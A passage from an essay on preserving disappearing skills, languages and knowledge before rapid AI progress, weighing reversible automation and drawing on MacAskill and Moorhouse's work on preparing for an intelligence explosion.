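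Automating reversible things first gives people a chance to learn from mistakes they can correct, though it does not store any information. A town could let machines schedule its buses this year and put off replacing its family court judges. If the bus timetable is bad, the town can restore the old one the next morning. Rebuilding a court would be much harder after the experienced judges had left and people had stopped trusting it. It is difficult to know which changes are reversible, and a reversible change can become irreversible as people with the old skills retire.

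Fist and colleagues designed tests for AI research that are also useful for deciding how much of this to do. They want governments to restrict only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to choose measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. Recording skills passes easily, since a film of a skilled potter is worth having even if no machine ever takes her job, but running two complete hospital systems for decades does not. Most of these measures also avoid the problem that makes AI hard to slow down, because a museum or a village can start without persuading its competitors to do the same.

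### What cannot wait for better machines

Future machines may be much better than people at saving information, which could be a reason to leave the job to them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider similar reasoning about a much wider set of problems, from new weapons to the ownership of resources in space. They expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into less than a decade, without human decisions speeding up to match. They ask readers to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

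They agree that people should leave some work until later. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. But early work is necessary when a problem arrives before AI can help with it, when an opportunity is about to close, or when the preparations take years. They do not discuss disappearing crafts or languages, but these conditions fit both well.

Researchers can interview the last speakers of a language only while those speakers are alive. Transcribing and translating the interview can wait, since a better machine can do both from the same recording. Similarly, a laboratory can store seeds now and let later researchers work out what the genes do. Where money is short, it should go to collecting material before analysing it. A quick first analysis is still worth doing while the speaker or craftsman is alive, because it may reveal gaps that only they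 can fill.

Agreements about the use of recorded knowledge also have to come early. A community may refuse to share its plant remedies unless it can control who profits from them, and negotiating these terms can take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that parties are more willing to share gains before they know who will benefit most. A drug company has less reason to offer a village good terms after its machines have learned the remedy from somebody else.

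MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting sooner as a way to slow the fastest period of change. If developers make some of the easier software improvements now, fewer will be left for AI to make all at once later, so the peak may be less extreme. This could lengthen the overlap that matters for information, but it would also leave less time to prepare. That trade-off would be bad for a language whose remaining speakers are in their eighties, but perhaps good for a profession with many young members who could work alongside the machines.

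Training people takes longer than any other preparation. If it takes 15 years to train a surgeon, a hospital that wants surgeons in the early 2040s who can operate without machines has to recruit students now, before anyone knows whether it will need them.
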